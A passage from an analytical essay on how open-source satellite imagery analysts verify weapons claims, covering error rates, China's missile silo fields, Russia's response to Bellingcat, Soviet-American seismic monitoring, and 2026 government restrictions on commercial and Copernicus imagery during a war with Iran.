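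A second check can remove most of the false sites. If the analyst checks the 59 flagged sites with another method that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, she will keep about 8 real sites and 2 or 3 false ones. But if both methods look for fences and monuments, the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

A distinctive pattern helps even more, because fewer innocent sites match it. If the first method wrongly flagged only one innocent site in a thousand, it would produce about one false alarm for every nine real finds. This is why the identification of the silo field at Yumen was so strong. Factories and barracks have fences too, but hardly anything else in a desert looks like more than a hundred identical domes 3 km apart.

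Readers of a published finding can rarely do this arithmetic, because they don't know how many places the analyst searched. Analysts publish the site that looked like a missile base and seldom mention the other places they checked. A group with several famous finds may therefore have an excellent method, or it may just have searched many places. The same problem would apply to searches for undeclared data centers.

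### What analysts do about it

The simplest safeguard is for analysts to state how sure they are. Lewis concluded that the Lavizan-3 site "probably does not house a secret centrifuge facility", a suitably cautious judgment given how much evidence he had. The CSIS report on Sakkanmol included a warning that some of its information might "prove to be incomplete or incorrect", though newspapers tend to drop such warnings.

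Publishing coordinates is useful because it lets skeptics examine the same site. Beyond Parallel (2025) gave the exact location of a North Korean missile base at Sinpung-dong and included a reference map. Kristensen also gave the exact location of the depot near Kunming, so readers could judge both the original claim and his correction.

A second analyst's check works best if that person starts with different evidence. Ashdown contrasts people who gather everything they can find into one coherent picture with good intelligence analysts, who judge each piece of information separately before combining it with the rest. The first method makes a better story, but a doubtful item can look solid because it fits the others. Ashdown also describes "research warrants", in which some cybersecurity researchers explain in their published reports why they undertook an investigation and how they justify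 each part of it. Such explanations would help readers of claims about weapons too, especially when the idea for the investigation came from a government or an exile group.

All of this is voluntary. Participants in discussions at the Stanley Center, an American foundation that works with analysts on ethics, doubted that a central authority for open-source work would be practical. Imposing standards on analysts would also raise free expression problems.

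For the center's study, Loehrke and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts and 8 journalists about times when they had been unsure whether to publish. The researchers concluded that ethical practice had lagged well behind analytical skill. They did not propose a code but pointed to the Berkeley Protocol, guidelines that human rights investigators had spent years developing.

Many of the analysts' stories, some altered to protect identities, are about findings that were correct. One analyst found what looked like an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear work. Official contacts clearly wanted the analyst to wait, perhaps because they were negotiating access for inspectors. The analyst published anyway, and inspectors still got in. Another analyst accidentally found an American and allied military operation in Africa and agreed not to publish. More careful fact-checking would not have settled whether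 to publish in either case.

### Are public errors corrected faster?

Lewis argues that public claims get better scrutiny than secret ones. His best example is a factory at Hasaka, in northeastern Syria. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), IAEA experts noticed from 2009 that it resembled the plans for an enrichment plant Libya had once meant to build. The suspicion became public in autumn 2011, when officials told the Associated Press about the resemblance in a story that Arab News carried.

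Paul-Anton Krüger, a German reporter, saw the logos of companies that supply the textile industry in pictures of the machinery on the factory's website, and began making calls. He soon reached the engineer who had run the project, who told him, "I built that thing!" It was a spinning mill, finished in 1984. Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) recounts that Lewis then found a Landsat picture from May 1984 with the building in it. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network had supplied Libya, made his first documented approach to a foreign customer in January 1984, long after work on the mill had begun.

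| Claim | Where it began | How long before good contrary evidence was public | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 Chinese warheads | In public | About ten weeks after a September 2011 talk; similar numbers had been in print since 1986 | Plutonium estimates and library research |
| Lavizan-3 | In public | Days or weeks | Old satellite pictures and a visitor |
| Camouflage at Sanjarian | In public | Days | A television series |
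| Hasaka enrichment plant | In secret, from 2009 | About two years, then weeks once public | A reporter's telephone calls |
| Reactor at Kumchang-ri, North Korea | In secret, leaked in 1998 | Months | An American inspection |

American satellites had photographed a large underground project at Kumchang-ri, and some intelligence analysts thought it might hold a secret reactor. Someone leaked this suspicion to the New York Times before the agencies had reached a judgment. The Clinton administration spent months negotiating access, and its inspectors found that the site was unsuitable for a reactor. Lewis contrasts this case with Lavizan-3, where public evidence discredited the story before it could disrupt the talks with Iran.

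These cases show that outsiders can correct a public error very quickly when the evidence is easy to get and someone cares enough to look for it, but they don't show that public methods are generally faster. The Kangson dispute went on for years, and only photographs from North Korea itself changed the debate. Intelligence agencies presumably correct many mistakes before outsiders hear of them, so their known errors are mostly the ones that lasted or leaked. Several of the best examples of public correction come from accounts by Lewis, who helped make the corrections.

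Nobody seems to have measured how often outside analysts are wrong. Ashdown asks how good their work is but says only that quality probably varies widely. To calculate an error rate, a group would have to record every site it examined, including the ones it dismissed, and check years later which judgments were correct.

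## Whether rivals trust outside analysts more than intelligence agencies

When a state challenges a rival's declaration with its own intelligence, the rival can call the evidence propaganda. Supporters of open-source work often say that outside analysts get around this problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Outside analysts can show all the evidence behind a finding.
2. A rival state can repeat the analysis.
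3. The analysts do not work for a state, so they have no national interest in the result.
4. Rival states will therefore discount the finding less than they would discount the same finding from an intelligence agency.

Outside analysts can usually show enough evidence for a government to repeat their work. The claim that they have no national interest is much harder to defend, and the public record gives it little support.

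### Showing the work

In its autumn 2021 article on the Chinese silo fields, the Federation of American Scientists printed the pictures it relied on and gave coordinates for individual sites. It located one silo at Jilantai to five decimal places of a degree, or about a meter on the ground. It also made an interactive map of each field with a slider for following the construction over time. The Pentagon waited until December 2025 to publish even the location and layout of the fields.

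Analysts don't always publish everything behind their findings, though. The Institute for Science and International Security based its 2002 assessment of Natanz partly on confidential sources. Image suppliers may forbid customers to pass on the original files, and analysts rarely list the places they examined and rejected. Still, a skeptic doesn't need all of this to check a particular site. Given a location and a date, they can look for another image, whoever supplied the original tip.

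Repeating the analysis takes money and trained interpreters, which an individual may lack but a government in an arms agreement can usually find. If that government suspects an American image company of altering or omitting pictures, it can use someone else's satellite images. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, for example, found the third silo field in European images.

### Checking without trusting

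If a stranger tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can check the multiplication yourself without knowing who he works for. But if he says he overheard a general discussing a secret missile base, you have to decide whether to believe him.

If an analyst claims that there is a large building at certain coordinates, a state with its own satellites can photograph the place and need not trust the analyst. If American researchers reported that the United States had left a site off its declaration, China could check for itself and would have good reason to. This is the best argument for outside analysts, and it doesn't depend on their being neutral.

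Most states have no satellites of their own to check an analyst's claims. They would have to buy pictures, often from companies the American government can influence, or take the analyst's word. Some of those states would have votes in a treaty's council, so their trust could decide whether an inspection goes ahead.

Even a rival with excellent satellites can check an accusation much more easily than an all-clear. One good picture may confirm that an undeclared site exists, but if analysts report that they searched a whole country and found nothing, a skeptic has to repeat the entire search or trust that they looked properly. The analysts' nationality and funding matter more for an all-clear, because analysts might have searched their own country less thoroughly than someone else's.

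Claims about a site's purpose require more trust than claims about what a picture of it shows. Two governments can agree that a picture shows a large fenced hall and still disagree about what happens inside. Estimates of smuggled chips require even more trust, because they depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

### Whose side the analysts are on

Analysts at American institutions found the fields at Yumen and Hami, and an institute of the US Air Force found the third. Müller cites research showing that many non-state users of satellite images come from Western countries and reproduce Western interpretations. Even an honest analyst who grew up in one country, reads its newspapers and hopes to advise its government will tend to find certain questions more interesting than others.

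Analysts' funding varies. The federation lists four American foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Ploughshares Fund, and no governments as supporters of its article on the silos. The investigative group Bellingcat has taken grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, which gets most of its money from the US Congress. A grant does not show that the funder influenced a finding. But Western governments also buy from the satellite companies, so a suspicious official in Beijing or Moscow can link almost any satellite picture to government money.

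The choice of targets is a more serious problem than the money. According to Müller, Lewis asked Eveleth in 2021 to check a "rumor that has been going around Washington" that China was dramatically expanding its force of intercontinental missiles. The Trump administration had already claimed that China would probably at least double its arsenal. After the second find, US Strategic Command announced that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along," according to Press TV (2021), an Iranian state broadcaster. To Beijing, this must have looked a lot like a coordinated campaign, though nothing published suggests that the US government directed the researchers.

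Selective attention can mislead even when every finding is correct. Suppose two rival states each hide ten sites, and analysts search the first state harder, so they find and publish five of its sites but only one of the second's. A reader who counted findings would conclude that the first state cheats five times as much. A government can produce the same effect by leaking tips only about its enemies.

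But a biased choice of target does not make any particular finding false. The silos at Yumen exist whether or not gossip in Washington prompted the search for them. The bias matters when someone uses a collection of findings to judge which side is more honest, or relies on the analysts to watch both sides equally.

Some analysts monitor their own country. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the size of the American arsenal, which it put at 5,244 warheads in 2023, and reports on how the United States handles its weapons. Its article *The C-17A Has Been Cleared To Transport B61-12 Nuclear Bomb To Europe* used a US Air Force instruction to show that a transport plane could now carry the newest American nuclear bomb to European bases. It also corrected people who had taken the instruction as proof that shipments had begun. Epoch AI has focused its satellite work on data centers in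 the United States.

This is good evidence that neither group simply serves American policy, but weaker evidence that they watch both sides equally. The United States publishes many documents and has most of the world's AI computing, so even an analyst with no concern for balance would spend a lot of time studying it. The fairest arrangement might be for Chinese analysts to examine American sites as eagerly as Americans examine Chinese ones, and to publish what they find.

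Analysts also have political views, which can differ from their government's. Müller says both groups that found silo fields favor nuclear restraint and arms control. The federation urged the Biden administration "not to overreact" and to talk to China. But in March 2022 the commander of America's nuclear forces told Congress that commercial pictures of the three fields had confirmed his warnings, and Müller concludes that the disclosures helped Washington justify modernizing its own arsenal. A Chinese official could accept that the researchers wanted arms control and still think their work helped the Pentagon. Cameron advises analysts to state their basic assumptions, such as whether they think nuclear superiority matters. This would help readers account for an analyst's views but would not change who benefits from the finding.

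### What China said about the silos

The Chinese government did not announce the silo fields and has avoided discussing them since. On 2 July 2021, two days after the Yumen story, Hu Xijin, editor of the Communist Party tabloid Global Times, responded in the paper's *WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41* (2021). He wrote that he did not know whether the sites were silos, but called Lewis an amateur for suggesting that they would hold DF-41s. The DF-41 travels by road, and Hu saw no point in giving up that mobility by putting it in a silo.

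Lewis probably picked the wrong missile, but Hu's reasoning was poor. China had also carried DF-31-class missiles on trucks for years, and the Pentagon now believes those missiles are in the silos.

Hu also accused the Washington Post and the researchers of trying to force China to make a statement about its nuclear plans. He advised the government to neither confirm nor deny the report and to "let the Western media imagine it". He saw that uncertainty as part of deterrence. Other Chinese commentators were dismissive for technical reasons. Liu and Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that military observers thought such silos would be obsolete and too easy to attack.

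The government has acted much as Hu advised. On 30 July the Foreign Ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami, according to Bugos and Masterson. The fullest official answer came on 4 January 2022, when Fu Cong, head of the ministry's arms control department, held a briefing in Beijing. Moritsugu (2022), in *China denies US report it’s rapidly growing its nuclear arms*, reports that Fu would not confirm the silos and said that nobody should estimate the size of China's arsenal from satellite photos. Lan Ha (2022), in *China urges US not to assess nuclear arsenal using satellite images*, reports that Fu also said the reports conflicted, since some described missile silos and others wind generators.

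Fu's point about warheads was valid, and the analysts had made it themselves, but he used it to avoid a much simpler question about the silos.

The official accounts gave Chinese readers little sign that anyone had asked about the silos. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2022) records that Fu took questions on nuclear policy but does not mention silos. Zhao Jia's *Ministry dismisses claims of nuclear capabilities* (2022), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports his denial of a dramatic build-up but also leaves out the silos.

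The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) calls this behavior puzzling because, if China built the silos to deter the United States, it could have pointed to them once they were public. The institute suggests that policymaking under Xi Jinping has become less consistent, or that China meant to unveil the fields when they were finished but the analysts revealed them first. Hu's column offers the simpler explanation that China gains from leaving its enemies unsure. If so, China's silence was part of its nuclear policy and is little evidence of whether Chinese officials found the researchers credible.

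### The wind-farm explanation

Tong Zhao (2021) wrote in *What's Driving China's Nuclear Buildup?* that Chinese state media outlets as authoritative as People's Daily and China Central Television had suggested that the supposed silos were windmills and that the United States was demonizing China.

The explanation was false but plausible, because there were wind turbines in the area. The federation saw some evidence that builders might put turbines between the silos at Yumen, and it gave the location of an American missile silo with windmills nearby. Lewis told a conference in October 2021 that wind turbines were going up around the silos. Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?* (2021) reports that he took them as a sign that something large in a nearly empty desert needed electricity. A visitor could have photographed a turbine near Yumen and concluded that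 the Americans had made a silly mistake.

The pictures of silo hatches that autumn should have ended the wind-farm theory, but it survived. *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy*, a 2023 opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, argued that turbine foundations might be the simpler explanation "until proven otherwise". It used GPT-4 to help turn a spreadsheet of wind projects into a map, and added approximate coordinates for the alleged missile sites from news reports. Such a map cannot show that a particular hole is for a turbine, only that a wind farm is nearby, which the federation had already considered.

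Being able to repeat an analysis is not enough to make people agree. An analyst can use public data to answer the wrong question, and a reader who wants to believe the result has little reason to notice.

### What Chinese specialists knew

Zhao, then based in Beijing, found that China's nuclear experts had stayed almost completely silent about the silos. Most did not seem to know what was going on and thought the subject too sensitive to debate. Some Chinese security experts asked him privately whether the silos were really windmills, and seemed surprised when he told them they might not be windmills.

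These people were better placed than almost anyone else in China to judge the pictures, yet they went to a colleague. This suggests that people who are able to check a claim do not always feel free to do so. An expert may also have found it safer to ask a quiet question than to download images of Chinese missile bases. Zhao blamed security rules that discouraged even academic discussion of basic facts.

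Lecture slides by Zhao (2024) state that Chinese experts had been unaware of the build-up and did not understand the reasons for it. In 2026, Semafor reported Zhao's judgment that many top officials were also unaware. Leveringhaus (2025) argues that the role of Chinese nuclear experts has diminished. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes Fiona Cunningham, who studies Chinese nuclear strategy, as finding that experts had not been closely involved in recent policy, although their views had once been close to the leadership's.

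Trust in outside analysts may therefore differ among groups within China. The leaders and the Rocket Force knew what they were building and didn't need satellite pictures of it. Experts and officials outside those groups could have learned something from the pictures, but they had good reasons not to discuss them. Some Chinese scholars do discuss the silos openly and accept that they are real. The two best known, Zhao and Hui Zhang, now work in the United States, which a Chinese official could use to discredit them.

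### Russia and Bellingcat

Russia has gone further than China and acted against the analysts themselves. In 2016 Bellingcat reported that the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 belonged to a Russian anti-aircraft brigade. In December 2020 it and its partners named Russian security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Within days, Vladimir Putin said the Navalny story was a way of publishing American intelligence material.

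Russia labeled Bellingcat a "foreign agent" in October 2021. In July 2022 it declared the group an "undesirable organization", which meant people in Russia could be prosecuted for working with it. Later that year Russian police put Christo Grozev, Bellingcat's lead investigator on Russia, on a wanted list.

Putin accused Bellingcat of being a front for American spies without presenting proof. But the group had made the accusation easier to make by using phone and travel records bought from people with access to Russian databases. Few readers could repeat that work or would want to. Outside analysts who rely on leaked or purchased personal data give up part of what distinguishes them from an intelligence agency, even if their conclusions are right.

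The airliner case allows a rough comparison. In 2018 a Dutch-led team of official investigators named the same Russian brigade that Bellingcat had named two years before, and Russia rejected both conclusions. The official team had police powers and evidence that it could not publish in full, while Bellingcat relied mostly on published photographs and videos.

### Are reactions to intelligence any different?

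The following table sets China's and Russia's responses to outside findings beside their responses to official claims.

| Claim | Who made it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Silo fields at Yumen and Hami, 2021 | Outside analysts | China would not confirm them; its state media suggested wind farms |
| Rapid growth of China's arsenal, 2021 | The Pentagon | A senior Chinese official called it untrue |
| Silo fields and a growing arsenal, 2023 | The Pentagon | China's defense ministry called the report exaggerated but did not explicitly confirm or deny the silos |
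| A Russian launcher shot down Flight 17 | Bellingcat, then official investigators | Russia rejected both findings |
| Russian troops massing near Ukraine, 2021–22 | US intelligence, with commercial images | Russia said the troops were exercising and denied any plan to invade |

The clearest difference is in Fu's briefing. He flatly denied the American officials' claim of a dramatic expansion, but he did not deny the silos. The public pictures may have made a denial too embarrassing. But Fu was also answering two different claims, and a word like "dramatic" is easier to dispute than a photograph. Two years later, the defense ministry responded to the Pentagon's report on the silos with an accusation of hype and no explicit denial, much the same response the researchers had received.

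Russia's response to the warnings about Ukraine fits the idea that images can change what an accused state argues about. In December 2021, a Washington Post article combined American intelligence with commercial images of Russian camps. Müller says Russia then argued that the images showed only military exercises, disputing the purpose of the deployment but not the presence of the troops. After the invasion, Russia stopped arguing with foreigners and passed laws limiting what Russian media could report about the war.

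Overall, these states treated outside findings about as badly as official ones, but their public statements are a poor measure of trust, because a guilty state already knows the truth and has reasons to deny it whoever makes the accusation. Reactions from states that did not already know the answer would be more useful. Those states have reasons to doubt intelligence agencies, since in February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

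Even rivals may use outside analysts' work when it suits them, though the evidence is slight. At the January 2022 briefing, Fu said that the United States and Russia held over 90% of all nuclear weapons. Müller notes that no state or international organization publishes figures for all nine nuclear arsenals, and that the most prominent source is the Federation of American Scientists. Fu may have had a Chinese intelligence estimate, but he was probably repeating a well-known share based on the federation's counts. If so, he relied on American researchers for the size of other countries' arsenals at the same briefing where he rejected estimates of China's arsenal based on satellite photos.

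### Experiments on the public

In *Private Eyes in the Sky* (2021), Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos used survey experiments to study how commercial satellite images affect public support for leaders and their foreign policies. In such experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story, then compare their opinions. Because the assignment is random, any consistent difference in opinion probably comes from the differences between the versions.

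They found that commercial images could shift opinion, either strengthening or weakening the effect of similar information from the government, depending on what the images showed. In their Good Authority article on the silos, they point out that such images can build public pressure for or against a confrontational policy.

The researchers tested how members of the public responded to information about foreign policy, so their results are useful evidence about publics but not about rival governments. They did not ask Chinese or Russian officials to judge an accusation against their own country. Officials can sometimes check the government's version against secret files, which members of the public usually can't do. An image also can't sway the public in an accused state unless people there see it, and state media in China barely reported the silos.

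A more relevant experiment would show officials from several countries the same picture of an undeclared site, telling some it came from a university and others it came from the CIA. It would be very difficult to run, and officials might not answer honestly. Until someone runs it, the claim that rivals discount outside analysts' findings less than those of intelligence agencies is a plausible guess.

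### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1986 American and Soviet scientists tried another approach, collecting evidence together so that both sides would find it credible. The dispute was over whether anyone could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that it could not reliably detect small Soviet explosions.

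In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the work for the American group, and his main partner was Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the academy. By July American seismologists had instruments running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 km from the Semipalatinsk test site. Two more stations in Kazakhstan followed, along with stations around the American site in Nevada.

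A seismometer records ground vibrations, and it can detect smaller explosions when it is closer to the test site and stands on quieter rock. American scientists brought the equipment to Kazakhstan and knew how it worked, so they did not have to trust Soviet measurements. Their Soviet colleagues worked beside them and could see that they were recording earth tremors rather than spying. In 1987 the teams set off chemical explosions of known size, which let them check how well the local rock carried a signal and how well the instruments recorded it.

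Neither partner was neutral. The American group favored a test ban and often sued its own government. The academy was a Soviet state institution, and Mikhail Gorbachev had an interest in showing that a ban was verifiable. The project could work without neutral partners because each side could watch how the other obtained the data.

The American monitoring in Kazakhstan needed Soviet permission. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments there during its tests. This seriously limited the monitoring's value for verification, because the instruments were off when they would have been most useful. Satellite analysts don't need the host country's permission, so they could photograph Yumen without asking the Chinese government.

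The two approaches would complement each other in an agreement today. Chinese and American researchers could choose sites in both countries, examine the same pictures and publish where they agreed and disagreed. Officials in either country would find it harder to dismiss a finding with one of their own scientists' names on it. But the Chinese scientists would need to be free to report something their government disliked. Zhao wrote in 2021 that candid exchanges between American and Chinese experts had become much harder, and the Chinese specialists who asked him about windmills were not willing to discuss the silos under their own names.

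## Who controls access to satellite images

Outside analysts depend on companies to sell them satellite images, and those companies are subject to their home governments. In 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, the main American suppliers restricted access to images of much of the Middle East. Planet, whose images had revealed the silos at Yumen, withheld almost four months of new images of Iran from most of its customers.

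### How a government can restrict a supplier

Since 1992, every American company that operates imaging satellites has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a civilian science agency. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) explains that the license lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power called shutter control. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, it is hard to challenge as an attack on press freedom. A 2020 rule change narrowed the power by requiring that a restriction cover only the "smallest area" and last only for the "shortest period necessary".

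The US government has never formally used shutter control, because it has had easier options. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. Congress can also restrict images of a particular place by law. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 limits how much detail American companies' images of Israel can show, according to *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* by Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian think tank that opposes the law.

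The government is also the largest customer of the main American suppliers. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50% last year, faster than the rest of the company. Such a supplier has good reason to agree to an official's request, and it knows that the official could follow up with an order. According to AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026), suppliers in practice set their own restrictions to avoid penalties.

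An informal government request to restrict images may be worse for outside analysts than a formal order, because the 2020 rules limit government orders but not a company's voluntary decisions. If a company agrees to such a request, analysts have no order to challenge in court.

### The Iran war, month by month

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. In its first days, journalists used commercial satellite images to show damage at American bases in the Gulf and to show that a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, was probably American. Iran said the strike killed 175 people. President Trump denied American involvement, but GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes that, according to numerous news organizations, a US military investigation later found the United States responsible.

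On 6 March Planet announced a 96-hour delay on new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. It told customers it had "genuine concerns of use of Planet data over Iran", according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said no government had required the change (The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*).

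On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all suppliers to withhold pictures of the region voluntarily and indefinitely. Planet agreed, applied the policy to all pictures since 9 March and expected it to last until the war ended (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It would still release some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. The company called this "a managed access model". Managed access can mean delaying, withholding or selectively releasing pictures of chosen areas, and Planet had done all three within a month.

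According to VOV's *Mỹ siết ảnh vệ tinh Trung Đông* (2026), Planet acknowledged that some American agencies, foreign governments and commercial customers still had unrestricted access, but did not name them. When Planet delayed pictures of Gaza in 2023, it gave journalists and nonprofits a separate channel with pictures in near real time, but it offered nothing similar for Iran.

Vantor, formerly Maxar, said that nobody in government had contacted it and that it was following its own long-standing policy. It can limit who orders new pictures or buys existing ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or where an adversary is attacking. It has restricted pictures of American bases for years. At first it promised journalists in its news program that it would not delay pictures of Iran, but it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. Most of the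 pictures it released to the wider media early in the war showed damage to Iranian sites, so anyone relying on them would have seen very little of the damage Iranian strikes did to American bases.

In early July, Planet reopened its archive for Iran. The release comprised roughly 250,000 high-resolution pictures taken since 9 March, showing nearly 800 military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. Access to images of most of the region, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, remained limited, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's reporting.

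The restrictions were in the news again in November, after the New York Times published an opinion piece by the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. The reports that followed mostly describe restrictions that had begun in the spring and give no date for any new ban, although Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, presented the piece as revealing "new pressures" on the companies. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), Planet had partly restored access to the region by the time the piece was ready.

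The House Intelligence Committee asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) describes the plan as covering the whole commercial imaging industry, but chiefly the government's regular suppliers. Ballinger and Toombs worry that the plan would give officials more control over what the companies sell to others. As of early December, the committee had only requested the plan.

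### Delays in Europe's free pictures

When American images became unavailable, many analysts turned to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation program. Its Sentinel-1 satellites use radar, and its Sentinel-2 satellites take ordinary pictures at 10 m resolution. Anyone can download the images from both, normally within hours of capture. In May, Antoine Rostand, the head of a French analysis company, said that Copernicus had continued to work without restriction, according to Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* (2026).

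He was apparently already wrong. On 29 October Bellingcat published a comparison of when the satellites took pictures and when the public could get them. According to Libnanews's (2026) summary, pictures of Israel, Gaza, part of the West Bank and the eastern Mediterranean had been arriving about 24 hours late since 28 March. Bellingcat also found restrictions over the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman. On 26 October the restricted area's boundary ran through Hebron, so pictures of one half of the city came out before pictures of the other.

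The EU had briefly made the delay for the Gulf of Oman public. On 13 July the Council of the European Union ordered a 24-hour delay in releasing satellite images of an area including the shipping routes to the Strait of Hormuz. The foreign ministers of all 27 member states approved it after an American diplomatic request in May, according to LB.ua's *ЄС затримує оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через війну* (2026). Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU withdrew it and declared it void. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found that earlier, in April 2025, Copernicus pictures of the Red Sea were missing for 24 to 48 hours at a time. The aim may have been to make it harder for Yemen's Houthis to target ships.

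The European Commission replied to Bellingcat's findings on 5 November. A spokesperson confirmed "restrictive measures" to protect European interests from possible threats, but would not say which areas they covered. According to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*, the spokesperson said that such measures stay unpublished unless the Council decides otherwise. The Commission did not comment on the July decision or its withdrawal.

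A day's delay is a nuisance for someone following ships or air strikes, but Geoawesome, a mapping website, points out that the pictures remain useful for later analysis. A day would make almost no difference to someone looking for missile silos. The secrecy is more troubling, because analysts who don't know about a delay may blame a missing picture on clouds or a technical fault. The Gulf of Oman case also shows that a request from the US government can affect a free public service run by other governments.

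| Supplier | Restriction | What is known in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | Withheld new pictures of most of the Middle East at the US government's request | Open again for Iran since July; partly restored elsewhere, with limits reported for Gaza and southern Lebanon |
| Vantor | Limits who can order new pictures or buy old ones where American and allied forces operate | A standing company policy; no end date announced |
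| Copernicus | Releases pictures of parts of the Middle East about 24 hours late | Confirmed in general terms on 5 November; no official list of areas or end date |

### Protecting troops and hiding damage

There is a serious security reason for the restrictions. On 27 March Iran struck Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, wounding at least 12 American service members and damaging refueling tankers and a radar plane. Shortly before, the Chinese company MizarVision had published detailed pictures of the base with the American aircraft labeled, according to Fox News' *Satellite images may have tipped off Iran before US base attack*. Nobody has shown that Iran used those pictures for the strike, but because aircraft move, a recent picture would help anyone trying to hit them.

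Yet there is no evidence that Iran used pictures from an American company, and it had other sources. Leaked Iranian documents obtained by the Financial Times indicate that Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought an orbiting satellite from the Chinese company Chang Guang in September 2024 and used it to watch American bases, including Prince Sultan. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that when the American companies stopped selling pictures, competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the same places.

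Sam Lair of the James Martin Center, where Lewis and Eveleth had worked, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that the indefinite delay was probably about embarrassment. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security nonprofit, told Space.com in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the restriction seemed to affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. Both were guessing at the government's motives. The case for a long delay is also better than they allow, because radars and fuel tanks don't move, and Iran could have used a two-week-old picture to see which ones it had missed and then fired again. But that argument can't justify withholding pictures of places with no American forces, such as Gaza.

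The biggest loss for journalists was speed. The investigator Benjamin Strick said outsiders most need pictures in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said even a two-week delay forces his team to qualify its findings until it can see the place.

Someone checking a weapons declaration can usually wait two weeks, but a state can build or repair a lot in four months. In March, Planet's pictures showed that air strikes had damaged two tunnel entrances and the access road at a reported Iranian missile base near Kangavar. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that pictures taken a few weeks later by Europe's Airbus showed freshly dug entrances and a paved road. Without a supplier outside the United States, the public might not have seen those repairs until July.

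Other suppliers filled only part of the gap. BBC's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* reports damage at 51 military sites, which reporters found using older Planet pictures and pictures from suppliers outside the United States. They thought the count was probably partial. The pictures Planet released in July covered nearly 800 sites. The two counts may use different definitions of a site, but the difference is large enough to suggest that outsiders had missed a lot.

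### Chinese pictures of American sites

If the United States can close American archives, Chinese companies are the obvious alternative. Chang Guang runs Jilin-1, China's largest commercial network of imaging satellites, and sells pictures and even whole satellites, as in Iran's case. MizarVision publishes labeled pictures of American forces but may not be taking them itself. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in a letter that Airbus satellites were the "most plausible" source of the pictures of Prince Sultan Air Base. An expert he consulted thought Chinese satellites were unlikely to have produced them. The letter doesn't show how MizarVision got the pictures, and they could have passed through several resellers.

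On 8 May the US State Department sanctioned four entities, including Chang Guang and MizarVision, for supplying satellite pictures that it said had helped Iran attack American forces. Business Today notes that the United States had already sanctioned Chang Guang in December 2023 over pictures for Russian forces in Ukraine. China's Foreign Ministry said the reports linking Chinese commercial satellites to Iranian strikes were untrue.

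In an arms agreement between the United States and China, analysts in each country could probably check the other using images from their own country's companies. Neither government has much reason to stop its companies, such as Planet in the United States and Chang Guang in China, from photographing the other's silos. Each would be much more likely to restrict images of its own territory. Vantor already restricts images of American bases, and China presumably has similar means of influencing its companies. Analysts would therefore find it easier to expose the rival government than their own. Most of the evidence against either country would come from its rival's companies, which would make that evidence easier to distrust.

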